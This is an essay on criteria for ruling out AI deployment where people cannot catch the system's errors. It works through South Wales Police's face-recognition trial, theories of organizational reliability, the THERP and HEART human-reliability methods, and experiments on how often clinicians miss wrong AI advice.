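# When an Organization Cannot Catch an AI System's Errors: Criteria for Ruling Out Deployment

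## Where the idea comes from

Several people often handle an AI system's output before it affects anyone. An operator reads it, a colleague may question it, and a supervisor may stop it. The surrounding organization consists of the people, procedures, communication channels and powers that stand between an output and its effect. Its members catch an error when they notice that an output is wrong and stop or undo its effect before it causes serious harm.

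In a short note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University argued against deploying AI wherever it is "impossible for the surrounding human organization to achieve high reliability". The term "high reliability" comes from research on organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents.

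Dietterich has stated the rule in a weaker and a stronger version. The sentence just quoted bars a use only where reliability cannot be achieved. A slide in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* bars AI unless we can ensure that the organization is highly reliable, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy it. Most workplaces would probably fail that stricter test. The weaker version is easier to defend, and it is the one for which Dietterich gives a worked example.

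### One technology, two settings

From 2017, South Wales Police used cameras and software at public events to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Dietterich took the force's published figures for 15 deployments, which showed 234 correct alerts and 2,451 false ones. These figures don't support Dietterich's description of the 234 as people caught with outstanding arrest warrants. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, counted only 18 arrests in the roughly ten months they studied, and the watchlists also held suspects, people of general interest to the police and, as a test, police officers. Their totals also differ from Dietterich's, with 144 confirmed matches out of 2,900 alerts.

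Dietterich did not know the force's procedures but could easily imagine good ones: someone checks every alert, someone looks for patterns in the false ones, and someone maintains the watchlist and its photographs. A revised version, AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), adds fallback methods for known weaknesses of the software, such as its handling of dark skin. Dietterich then considered a proposal to add face recognition to US police body cameras. (South Wales had listed body-worn video among the uses it wanted to test.) A single officer confronting a person believed to be armed could not handle a false alert carefully, and Dietterich could think of no organizational design that would change this.

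The Cardiff evaluation shows how good the guess about South Wales was. When the software raised an alert, an operator in a van compared the two photographs and either dismissed the match or sent a nearby team, usually two officers, to stop the person, ask for a name and check identification. At the Champions League final in June 2017, the system produced 2,632 alerts over four days and operators confirmed 78. Chief Constable Matt Jukes said that the police had wrongly arrested nobody, according to the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. At three rugby internationals in early 2018, operators confirmed 22 alerts, and officers on the street found that at least 7 of these had matched the wrong person. So the operators let through a good many errors, which the officers caught by stopping people for a short conversation.

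The arrangement still did not run smoothly. Davies and colleagues saw street teams called away to other duties, an alert that reached the operator 90 seconds late, and operators who did not log their decisions. After the first event, new operators got brief instructions from a colleague but no formal training. Dietterich was right that the force could build a reliable procedure, but it did not have one on the first day. The force could tolerate mistakes while it learned, but the officer with the body camera cannot.

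### What 91.3 percent measures

Dietterich reports a "false alarm rate" of 91.3 percent for South Wales. This is the false alert share, the fraction of alerts that were wrong (2,451 of 2,685). It does not mean that the software misjudged nine faces in ten, because the error rate per face is calculated over every face scanned, and most of those set off no alert.

Nobody has published how many faces the cameras scanned in the 15 deployments. In the litigation over the trial, the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) put the total at around 500,000 faces over some 50 deployments. The 2,451 false alerts are about half a percent of that total. The true rate was higher, because the 15 deployments covered only some of those faces, but it could have reached 91 percent only if the cameras had scanned fewer than 2,700 faces across those 15. *R (Bridges) v CCSWP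 and SSHD* (Haddon-Cave and Swift, 2019), the High Court judgment in the same case, reports that they scanned about 21,500 at a single rugby match in November 2017.

The share comes out high because the people the police want are rare. Suppose *n* faces pass the camera and *w* of them belong to people on the watchlist. The software recognizes a fraction *h* of those, and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else. Then

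false alert share = *f*(*n* − *w*) / [*f*(*n* − *w*) + *hw*]

Take the rugby crowd of 21,500 and suppose, for illustration, that 10 of them are on the list and the software recognizes 8.

| Wrong alerts per face scanned (*f*) | False alerts | Correct alerts | False alert share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 107.5 | 8 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 21.5 | 8 | 73% |
| 0.01% | 2.1 | 8 | 21% |

A system that correctly ignores 99.5 percent of innocent passers-by can still produce alerts that are nearly all wrong when very few people in the crowd are on the list. If 1,000 people in the same crowd were on the list, the 0.1 percent setting would give about 20 false alerts and 800 correct ones, so fewer than 3 percent of alerts would be false. That low share would come from having more listed people in the crowd, not from better software.

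The user can also change *f* by adjusting the threshold for alerts. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert when the score is above the threshold. South Wales Police began at 0.55, on the supplier's advice, which Davies and colleagues judged too low. At an Elvis festival that September, with the threshold at 0.60, better photographs and a much smaller crowd, 11 of 18 alerts were correct. Nation.Cymru reports that by August 2025 the force had gone six years and more than 80 deployments without a false alert. Dietterich's figure therefore describes an early trial and is a poor guide to current face recognition. However, a higher threshold also makes the software miss more wanted people, and counts of alerts don't include those misses.

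### Normal accidents

Dietterich assumes that some organizations can achieve high reliability and that others cannot. Social scientists had been arguing about this since the 1980s.

The pessimistic side starts with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the failure of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His explanation rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Where a system has both, a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. At Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what the plant was doing, and a minor local problem escalated faster than they could respond. "The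 system caused the accident, not the operators", Perrow wrote, as quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019). Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are inherent in the system's design, though they may be rare.

Perrow also doubted the usual remedy of adding backups. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the point with the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. The first seal's failure led the second to fail, and having a backup had helped persuade managers to launch in the cold.

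### High-reliability organizations

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for the opposite case, studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other operations that seemed very likely to fail but seldom did. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she began the work with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin in the mid-1980s and that Karl Weick soon joined them. Dietterich came to this research through Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which reports that the US Navy adopted similar practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them shot down an Iranian airliner.

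In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five habits. Some of the examples here come from the original research, and others come from later cases that fit the habits.

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff report and study every mistake and near miss, and they treat a quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. After the Champions League final, South Wales Police recognized that poor watchlist photographs were producing false alerts, and changed how custody staff across the force took pictures.
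- Reluctance to simplify. People keep several explanations in play. Dietterich's slides mention a bank that sees an unusually large card payment: it may be fraud, or the customer may have just bought a house and be furnishing it.
- Sensitivity to operations. Somebody always knows what the system is doing at that moment. Dietterich's counterexample is the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew believed that one slider controlled both engines when it controlled only one.
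- Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises and keep options open for recovery. An aircraft carrier's crew can delay incoming planes or divert them elsewhere.
- Under-specification of structures, or in later versions deference to expertise. Authority goes to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. On a carrier the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing.

Weick (2007) describes the opposite practices in organizations that got into trouble. People missed small failures and accepted simple diagnoses, and experts deferred to their superiors.

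### Can an organization be made reliable?

Perrow's view implies that good habits cannot protect an organization that runs a complex, tightly coupled system, and that the only sure protection is to redesign the system or do without it. The Berkeley group's view implies that much depends on culture and training, so almost any organization might learn to run such a system safely. Scott Sagan tested the two views in *The Limits of Safety*, a history of near misses with US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. Leveson and colleagues admire the book but point out that readers can take its evidence as a record of either luck or defenses that held every time, which is why a low accident count will not settle the disagreement.

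They criticize both camps. Perrow classified whole industries by complexity and coupling, but the classification predicts accidents poorly. Commercial aviation is in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, yet its accident rate is remarkably low. Manufacturing is in the safest corner, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded in a footnote that the placements might be partly circular, since a low accident rate could have suggested that an industry was loosely coupled.

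The Berkeley researchers picked organizations that already had good records, so they could not show that the habits caused the records. They also studied unusually favorable cases, with stable technology, nearly complete technical knowledge and, on aircraft carriers in peacetime, no goal that competed with safety. Few organizations that adopt AI have these conditions. South Wales Police, for example, replaced its face-recognition algorithm midway through the trial, and the supplier never told the force how either version calculated a match.

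Even the example of the sailor who can abort a landing is weaker evidence than it seems. Leveson and colleagues note that the sailor is allowed to make only one decision, to abort, which almost always leads to a safe state. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft, so the power to stop protects people only if stopping is safe.

Leveson and colleagues replace both theories with attention to the design of the particular system, because designers can often choose how tightly to couple it. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it matters. Their position is the most useful of the three for judging Dietterich's contrast. In South Wales an alert had no effect until an operator and then a street team had acted on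 it, and the police could build as much slack into that process as they liked. In an armed confrontation the other person sets the pace, and no police procedure can slow it down. Dietterich took the rule from the optimists, but Perrow's tight coupling is the reason to call reliability "impossible" here. The engineers' favorite remedy, removing the hazard, supports the same conclusion, that the alert should be kept out of the confrontation.

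### The people who do the checking

Automation bias can make a human check fail even when there is time for it. The term covers both accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it and missing a problem because the machine missed it too. It can affect even procedures that look careful. South Wales also used the software to search old custody photographs for unidentified suspects, and several operators there told Davies and colleagues that they tested a possible match by raising the similarity threshold and running the search again. They grew more confident when the same face came back, but this was hardly new evidence, because the same algorithm had compared the same two pictures. Large numbers of false alerts can also weaken a human check, in a different way. At the Champions League final they left operators bored and frustrated, and the evaluators worried that long shifts in front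 of the screen would make operators "face blind".

Human oversight means that a person can review an AI system's output and reject it or halt the system. It is useful only if that person has enough information to form a separate judgment, enough time to use it, and the authority to act on it. The two courts that heard the South Wales case gave human oversight different weight. In the lower court, Haddon-Cave and Swift called the operator's review of each match an important safeguard. The Court of Appeal accepted that at least two people had to agree before the police stopped anyone, but held that this did not relieve the force of its legal duty to find out whether the software was biased. It added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about identification evidence. Fussey, Davies and Innes add in *'Assisted'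 Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* that officers' discretion and the technology shape each other, so the overseer's judgment is never wholly separate from the system.

### Why accuracy does not answer the question

A more accurate model may not solve this problem, though a developer may argue that it will. If *e* is the chance that an output is wrong and *c* is the chance that somebody catches the error in time, the share of outputs that do harm is *e*(1 − *c*). When a model errs 5 percent of the time and people catch 99 percent of its errors, one output in 2,000 does harm. When a model errs only 1 percent of the time but nobody can catch its errors, one output in 100 does harm, which is twenty times the rate for the less accurate model.

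A test of the model measures *e* but not *c*, which depends on the setting and can differ between a police van and a body camera that run identical software. Better accuracy can even lower *c*, if people who rarely see an error stop looking for one. The value of *c* is likely to be lowest under four conditions: time pressure, a lone operator, irreversible consequences, and the lack of an independent second check.

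## Four conditions that stop errors being caught, and how to measure them

Two assessors who examine the same proposal should agree on whether a condition is present, so each condition needs something that they can time or count. It helps to see first where those measurements go. The share of outputs that do harm, multiplied by the number of decisions and the size of the harm, gives

expected uncaught harm = *N* × *e* × *m* × *H*

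Here *N* is the number of decisions that rest on the AI system's output, *e* is its error rate, *m* is the probability that the people around it miss an error (1 − *c* in the earlier notation), and *H* is the average harm from a missed error. Suppose an insurer's system settles 10,000 claims a year and gets 2 percent wrong, and staff miss 10 percent of those errors. Of the 200 errors, staff miss 20, which cost $100,000 at $5,000 each.

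Time pressure, a lone operator and the lack of a second check raise *m*. Irreversibility raises *H* and can also raise *m*, because people then have to catch the error before it takes effect.

The formula is crude. It uses a single miss rate for all errors, although plausible-looking errors are harder to spot and may also be the most expensive. It omits the harm reviewers do when they overrule a correct output. Where the harm is injury or death, reporting the expected number of missed errors at each level of severity is more honest than converting everything into one sum of money.

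### Time pressure

People can catch an error only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time window

The time window runs from the AI output to the first serious harm it can cause. The time to notice includes any delay before the output reaches a person.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on Perrow and on high-reliability research to list what determines whether people can step in: the delay before an output takes effect, how visible the system's internal state is, how often somebody looks at it, and how easily an operator can correct a fault. The paper asks only for the delay's order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours), which is often enough to tell whether people can step in. How often somebody looks can matter just as much, because an operator who reads the log once a day will typically notice an error half a day late, however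 quickly they react.

When the two sides of the inequality are close, averages can mislead. A team that responds in 20 seconds on average will sometimes take 40, and a window that is usually 30 seconds will sometimes be 15. Drills give a better measure. The assessors plant errors without warning and record the share that people notice but act on too late. They could count time pressure as present if that share exceeds 1 in 20. This threshold is arbitrary, but agreeing on it before the drills prevents an argument afterwards. Late responses also add to *m*. If people miss 10 percent of errors and act too late on 20 percent of those they notice, they fail to stop 28 percent of errors (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

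### A lone operator

A lone operator is someone who must judge and act on an output when no one else can question it in time. To test for this, the assessor tries to name a second person who would see the case and could reach the operator within the time window. A supervisor on call does not count if calls take ten minutes to return and the window is two minutes. The assessor can measure how long calls take to return by making a few test calls.

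Workload and authority determine how much a lone operator can do. Workload is the number of outputs per hour multiplied by the minutes it takes to check each one properly. Forty alerts an hour at two minutes each take 80 minutes to check, so the operator can properly check at most three-quarters of them. Authority means that operators may reject the system's recommendations without asking permission. The written policy is weak evidence of this, and the log of their decisions is better. If operators have accepted several thousand recommendations and rejected none, either the system was right every time, or the operators missed its errors or did not feel free to reject them. Planting errors and then talking to the operators can show which.

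This condition overlaps with the lack of an independent second check, but either can occur without the other. For example, an automatic limit on payment size can check a clerk who works alone. Two officers who read the same screen are not alone, but neither independently checks the other.

### Irreversibility

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and a six-point scale is probably as fine as assessors can use consistently.

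| Level | What it takes to put things right | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing: someone undoes the action at no cost | A draft reply that a clerk deletes |
| 1 | A little time or money | A blocked bank card that works again the same day |
| 2 | Full compensation | A wrongly refused claim that the insurer later pays with interest |
| 3 | Compensation for only part of the harm | A night in a police cell |
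| 4 | Nothing can repair it, and the person lives with it | A lost limb |
| 5 | Nothing can repair it, and the person dies | A fatal drug dose |

The condition is present from level 3 upward. The score depends on the worst outcome that is reasonably likely, and assessors will disagree about what that is. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One assessor trusts the backup cooling and expects a lost day of production. Another assumes that the backup also fails and expects to lose the reactor core. A third thinks the containment could fail too, which would harm millions of people. Each assessor should therefore write down which safeguards they assume will work. Those safeguards must not include the reviewers whose ability to catch errors is being assessed.

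Williams and Yampolskiy have their own "correctability" scale, which runs from 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial). It rates how easily an operator can manage a fault, for instance by switching the AI off or handing over to a backup, so it cannot replace a scale of harm. They gave a robot vacuum cleaner a 5 because its owner can reset it or clean by hand, and they estimated the worst damage at a few hundred dollars. They added in a footnote that a similar robot had since become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

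### No independent second check

An independent second check is a review by a person or system that can stop the action and does not share the first reviewer's information, incentives or weaknesses. Many workplaces have checks that look independent. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) found that dangerous industries rely heavily on people checking each other, despite little evidence that this works. At a British nuclear operator, two-person checks had become a habit. Staff assumed the other person would spot any mistake and were reluctant to challenge someone senior.

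The definitions Watson and Sides collected are stricter than this practice. Under one used in health care, the first practitioner does not tell the second what to expect. In the nuclear industry, independent verification means that another person confirms the result at a different time and place. They also distinguish checks made before an action from checks that reveal an error afterwards. The later checks help only if somebody can still correct the error.

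The assessor should check whether the second reviewer sees the original evidence or only the AI system's output, and whether the same flaw could mislead both reviewers. The second reviewer must also be able to stop the action without anyone else's agreement.

Nuclear engineers have a method for estimating how much a shared weakness raises the chance that two people both fail. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1983) describes it as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The method defines five levels of dependence between two people's failures, ranging from zero, where the first reviewer's miss has no bearing on the second's, to complete, where the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed. Let *b* be the share of errors that the second reviewer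 would miss when working alone. The table assumes that *b* is 10 percent and that the first reviewer also misses 10 percent, or 100 of 1,000 AI errors.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer repeats a miss | Value at *b* = 0.1 | Errors that both miss, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | *b* | 0.10 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*b*) / 20 | 0.145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*b*) / 7 | 0.229 | 22.9 |
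| High | (1 + *b*) / 2 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 100 |

An independent second reviewer catches 90 of the 100 errors that the first reviewer let through, while a highly dependent one catches 45. At the insurer, the independent reviewer would cut the yearly loss from $100,000 to $10,000. The dependent one would cut it only to $55,000, which saves $45,000 and may not cover the reviewer's salary.

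Better training helps a highly dependent reviewer catch few additional errors. If *b* falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the pair still misses 50.5 errors in 1,000. Moving the same reviewer from high to low dependence, with no gain in skill, reduces that to 14.5. Giving the second reviewer different evidence therefore prevents more missed errors than finding a better one.

Choosing the level takes judgment. A draft of the handbook on file with the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, contains guidelines but no fixed rules. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when two people are alike in training, status and responsibility. Under the guidelines, an analyst in doubt should assume the higher level. Zero dependence between a worker and the person checking the work is "most unusual".

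Swain and Guttmann use a tax return to illustrate the levels of dependence. A firm that prepares the return from a customer's records depends on them completely, so it cannot catch a false but believable expense. People who check their own sums by adding the column again from the top are highly dependent on their first attempt. If they add it from the bottom, dependence is low. If they wait a day, the second calculation is practically independent of the first, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

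A reviewer who sees only an AI system's summary of a case is in the same position as the tax firm. When the South Wales operators reran a search at a higher threshold, it was like adding the same column from the top. A second AI model trained on much the same data probably also belongs near the high end, although nobody designed these levels for AI.

The equations are not fully reliable. For low, moderate and high dependence, they move the second reviewer's miss rate about 5, 15 and 50 percent of the way toward 100 percent. Swain and Guttmann chose these values because they gave believable results for power plants, and the draft calls them interim. Herberger and Boring's *Human Failure Event Dependence* (2016) showed that the equations can also break the laws of probability. If one event has a 70 percent chance and another a 4 percent chance, both can happen together at most 4 percent of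 the time, but the equation for complete dependence gives 70 percent. This problem does not arise when the miss rates are equal, as in the table. Herberger and Boring also criticize THERP for ignoring negative dependence, in which one person's failure makes the other's less likely. Two reviewers with opposite blind spots could together miss fewer than 10 errors in 1,000.

### How much the conditions raise one person's errors

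Jerry Williams proposed another method in 1985, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART. The analyst picks one of nine types of task, each with a basic error probability, and multiplies that probability for every "error-producing condition" present. There are 38 of these conditions, and three of them are close to the ones defined above:

- a shortage of time to detect and correct errors, up to ×11
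- no obvious means of reversing an unintended action, up to ×8
- little or no independent checking, up to ×3

*Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) includes the full table, and David Embrey's chapter in *Human factors for engineers* has the same three values. HEART has no multiplier for working alone, but it does have a small penalty for each person beyond the number a task needs.

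The multipliers are maximums. If the analyst judges that a condition is present to a degree *p*, between 0 and 1, a multiplier *M* becomes (*M* − 1)*p* + 1. Suppose a clerk approves payments that an AI system proposes, and this counts as a routine, rapid task with a basic error probability of 0.02. If the shortage of time is at 30 percent of its worst, the difficulty of reversal is at 10 percent, and nobody checks the clerk's work, the multipliers are 4, 1.7 and 3. The clerk's error probability is then 0.02 × 4 × 1.7 × 3, or about 0.41. Removing the time pressure would lower it to 0.10, and adding an independent checker instead would lower it to 0.14.

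A second analyst who put the shortage of time at 60 percent would get a probability of 0.71 for the same clerk. With all three conditions at their worst, the result is 5.28, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

The evidence behind the multipliers is thin. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their standard for usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, including the three listed here, but in some cases only because no new evidence contradicted them. They did find support for the ×11 multiplier. Williams's company paid for part of the work, so he was not a disinterested reviewer. Embrey adds that the underlying experiments rarely use tasks as complex as real ones and usually vary one condition at a time, though conditions probably interact in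 real work.

Some evidence supports HEART. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study of medication errors, cites a validation by Kirwan and colleagues in which estimates from HEART, THERP and a third method correlated with known error rates. This correlation means that the methods rank tasks sensibly, and Bell and Williams likewise say that the size of the effects is more doubtful than their order. HEART can therefore support a claim that severe time pressure does more damage than a missing checker, but not a claim that a particular clerk will miss 41 percent of errors. To estimate how many errors a clerk will miss, an assessor needs experiments on people who review AI output, and these often find high miss rates.

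Combining the two methods can also count a condition twice. An analyst who uses THERP for the second reviewer should therefore leave the ×3 out of HEART. The ×8 covers only the extra chance of human error, so the damage from an irreversible mistake still belongs in *H*.

### Which conditions are enough

Time pressure is the only condition that can defeat every human check by itself. If the window is shorter than the fastest possible response, *m* equals 1, however many skilled people are watching. Extra reviewers may even make things worse, because one person who needs 20 seconds can meet a 30-second window, but two such people working one after the other cannot. Time pressure this severe still doesn't always justify a ban, because the harm may be a sum of money that the company can repay. In that case, the company can use the formula to decide whether to deploy.

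Time pressure and irreversibility together are normally enough to rule out a use, because nobody can stop an error in time or repair it afterwards.

Irreversible harm alone is not enough reason to stop a use. An amputation cannot be undone, but surgeons plan it for days, several doctors can examine the patient, and any of them may call it off. A lone operator or a missing second check is also not enough reason when mistakes are easy to fix, since it only keeps *m* at one person's miss rate. The case is much worse when a lone operator works without a second check and the harm is irreversible, even with plenty of time. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of 1,000 errors then leaves 100 people with harm that nobody can undo. That combination should stop the use in its current form, but it does not show that the use cannot be fixed.

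### Cannot be caught, or cannot be caught yet

If a different arrangement would let people catch the system's errors, the organization should make that change before it deploys the system. Dietterich's weaker rule covers the case where people could not catch the errors under any arrangement.

The assessor can tell the cases apart by asking who controls each condition. An organization can nearly always hire a second reviewer or give an operator the authority to refuse. It can sometimes make an action reversible by taking it in small steps or making it provisional for a day. It can also sometimes extend the time window, as when a bank holds a payment for an hour, but it may have no way to do so when an opponent or a physical process sets the pace.

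NASA's ranking of remedies for human error also applies well to AI systems. The best remedy is a design in which the error cannot happen, followed by reducing how often it happens, helping people detect and correct it, and limiting the damage. Organizations that worry about an AI system tend to start with a human reviewer, which is only the third remedy. It may be better to prevent the system from triggering the dangerous action at all. If that is impossible, capping what any single output can do will at least limit the damage.

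A use should be ruled out if nobody can describe a workable way to break the combination of conditions that stops errors being caught. If such an arrangement exists only on paper, the verdict is "change the setting first" until drills show that the arrangement works. High cost does not make reliability impossible. If a second reviewer would cost more than the system saves, the company has a good reason to drop the project, but that does not justify running the system without the reviewer. A use that has been ruled out can be reconsidered if someone later finds a way to allow more time to catch errors or make the action reversible.

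### When an unchecked system may still be better

Defenders of a system that fails these tests can reasonably argue that people make mistakes too, and that an AI system nobody checks may still do less harm than the practice it replaces.

That can be true, and the formula gives the condition, assuming that the number of decisions and the harm per missed error stay the same. If people now err at a rate *e*ₕ and their colleagues miss a fraction *m*ₕ of those errors, the share of decisions with an uncaught error is *e*ₕ × *m*ₕ. Nobody catches the AI system's errors, so its error rate has to be lower than that product. The table assumes that people err 5 percent of the time and that each colleague misses 10 percent of errors.

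| Present practice | Human errors that get through | Accuracy an unchecked AI must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody checks | 5% | 95% |
| One colleague checks | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Two highly dependent colleagues check | 0.275% | 99.725% |
| Two independent colleagues check | 0.05% | 99.95% |

The reply is therefore strongest where people already work alone and unchecked, since the AI system then only has to beat one unaided person.

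The threshold changes with the number of decisions and the severity of errors. AI lowers the cost of each decision, so an organization may make more of them. If it makes ten times as many with half the error rate, it does five times the harm, assuming the average harm per error stays the same. Errors may also become more harmful when the same flaw affects every site on the same day.

The proof would require testing the system and people on the same cases, in the setting where the system will be used, and measuring the human error rate rather than assuming it. The test would have to be large, because showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 0.5 percent takes about 600 consecutive cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.05 percent takes about 6,000. These numbers hold only if the cases are a fair sample of real work and the errors are independent. The test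 should also include people working with the system's advice, where they have time to use it, because current practice may not be the best alternative.

Some automatic safety systems in aircraft already act without a pilot's approval, so the exception does exist in practice. But whoever wants to deploy should supply the evidence, since they have the system and the test data. It is reasonable to follow Dietterich's stricter rule here, which rules out a use that people cannot check unless that comparison has been made.

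### Other tests for refusing deployment

Williams and Yampolskiy come closest to the four conditions, but their rules mostly add safeguards. If the delay is very short and few people are watching, they recommend monitoring. If operators cannot correct the system or take it offline, they want a backup that does not use AI. If the system could do significant damage to bystanders or future generations, they require an ethics committee to oversee it. None of the rules requires the organization to refuse deployment, although the ethics committee presumably could.

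Other researchers ask whether the system should exist before asking who will check it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) starts from validity, which roughly means that a tool measures what its users think it measures. The paper turns this idea into questions for people to discuss, and answer on the record, when they consider building a predictive algorithm for a high-stakes decision. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan) questions the legitimacy of decision-making algorithms that optimize predictive accuracy.

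A system can pass all four conditions and still fail these tests. If an algorithm predicts the wrong thing, unlimited time and several independent reviewers may not help, because the reviewers could all be checking its answers against the wrong target. Conversely, face recognition has a clear right answer, since the person either is or is not on the watchlist, but it can still be unusable where nobody has time to check. A proposal should have to pass both kinds of test, and it makes sense to begin with validity, which people can discuss before anyone builds a system or runs a drill.

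## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

The insurer's staff in the example above missed 10 percent of the AI system's errors. Real reviewers in some recent experiments did much worse, letting through more than half of the errors when the output looked plausible and checking it took effort.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Experiments rarely report the miss rate *m* itself. More often they report a drop in accuracy, or the share of all decisions that AI advice made worse, and *m* has to be calculated from those figures.

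### Doctors given wrong advice

The highest miss rates come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

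| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Errors that got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

If the insurer's staff missed errors as often as the very experienced radiologists, the yearly loss would be about $545,000 instead of $100,000. The suggestions do not explain every miss, because the readers also misread about one mammogram in five when the suggestion was right. But whatever caused the misses, a hospital could not have relied on these readers to catch the system's errors.

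*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating doctors had first taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the doctors given error-free recommendations.

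Both averages include three cases in which everyone had good advice. If the whole gap came from the other three, the doctors with wrong advice got about 62 percent of those right, which makes *m* about 38 percent. With the trial's adjusted figures, *m* is closer to 46 percent. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the miss rate among those who read the wrong advice was probably higher.

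The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but the trial's design cannot fully establish that. The comparison group could consult correct advice, and no group worked without access to ChatGPT's recommendations, so some of the doctors who failed might have failed on their own. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did compare performance with and without AI support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes the study as finding that correct support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level.

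### Ten seconds per image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

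The most important distinction was whether an estimate fell above or below 25 percent, the level that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. The researchers counted how often an expert switched from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with a mistaken AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7 percent in each case).

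That 7 percent is a share of all 280 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not a miss rate. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line in a quarter of them, or 70, the 19 cases would be 27 percent of its errors. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary inconsistency, since people repeating a difficult visual estimate two weeks later will not always land on the same side of 25 percent.

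The countdown's effect is easier to interpret, because these problems apply to both halves of the experiment. With so few cases, the study could have missed a 50% increase or even a near doubling, but it is very unlikely to have missed the elevenfold increase that HEART allows for the worst shortage of time. The ten-second limit was probably far from the worst shortage, since pathologists usually make these estimates at a glance.

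Time pressure did make the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they moved from 0.48 to 0.54. In the overturned cases, their average error also rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But there were only 19 such cases with time pressure and 19 without, and the errors varied widely, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less.

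Under the countdown, the AI also cut the experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2, so a ban on AI advice whenever people are in a hurry would have made these estimates worse.

### When errors are rare

People watching for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on, according to research summarized in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to AI and concludes that checking very accurate output can take more resources than checking poor output.

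Reviewers can also choose how carefully to check AI output, and good experience with a system gives them a reason to check less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users. One of them checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well.

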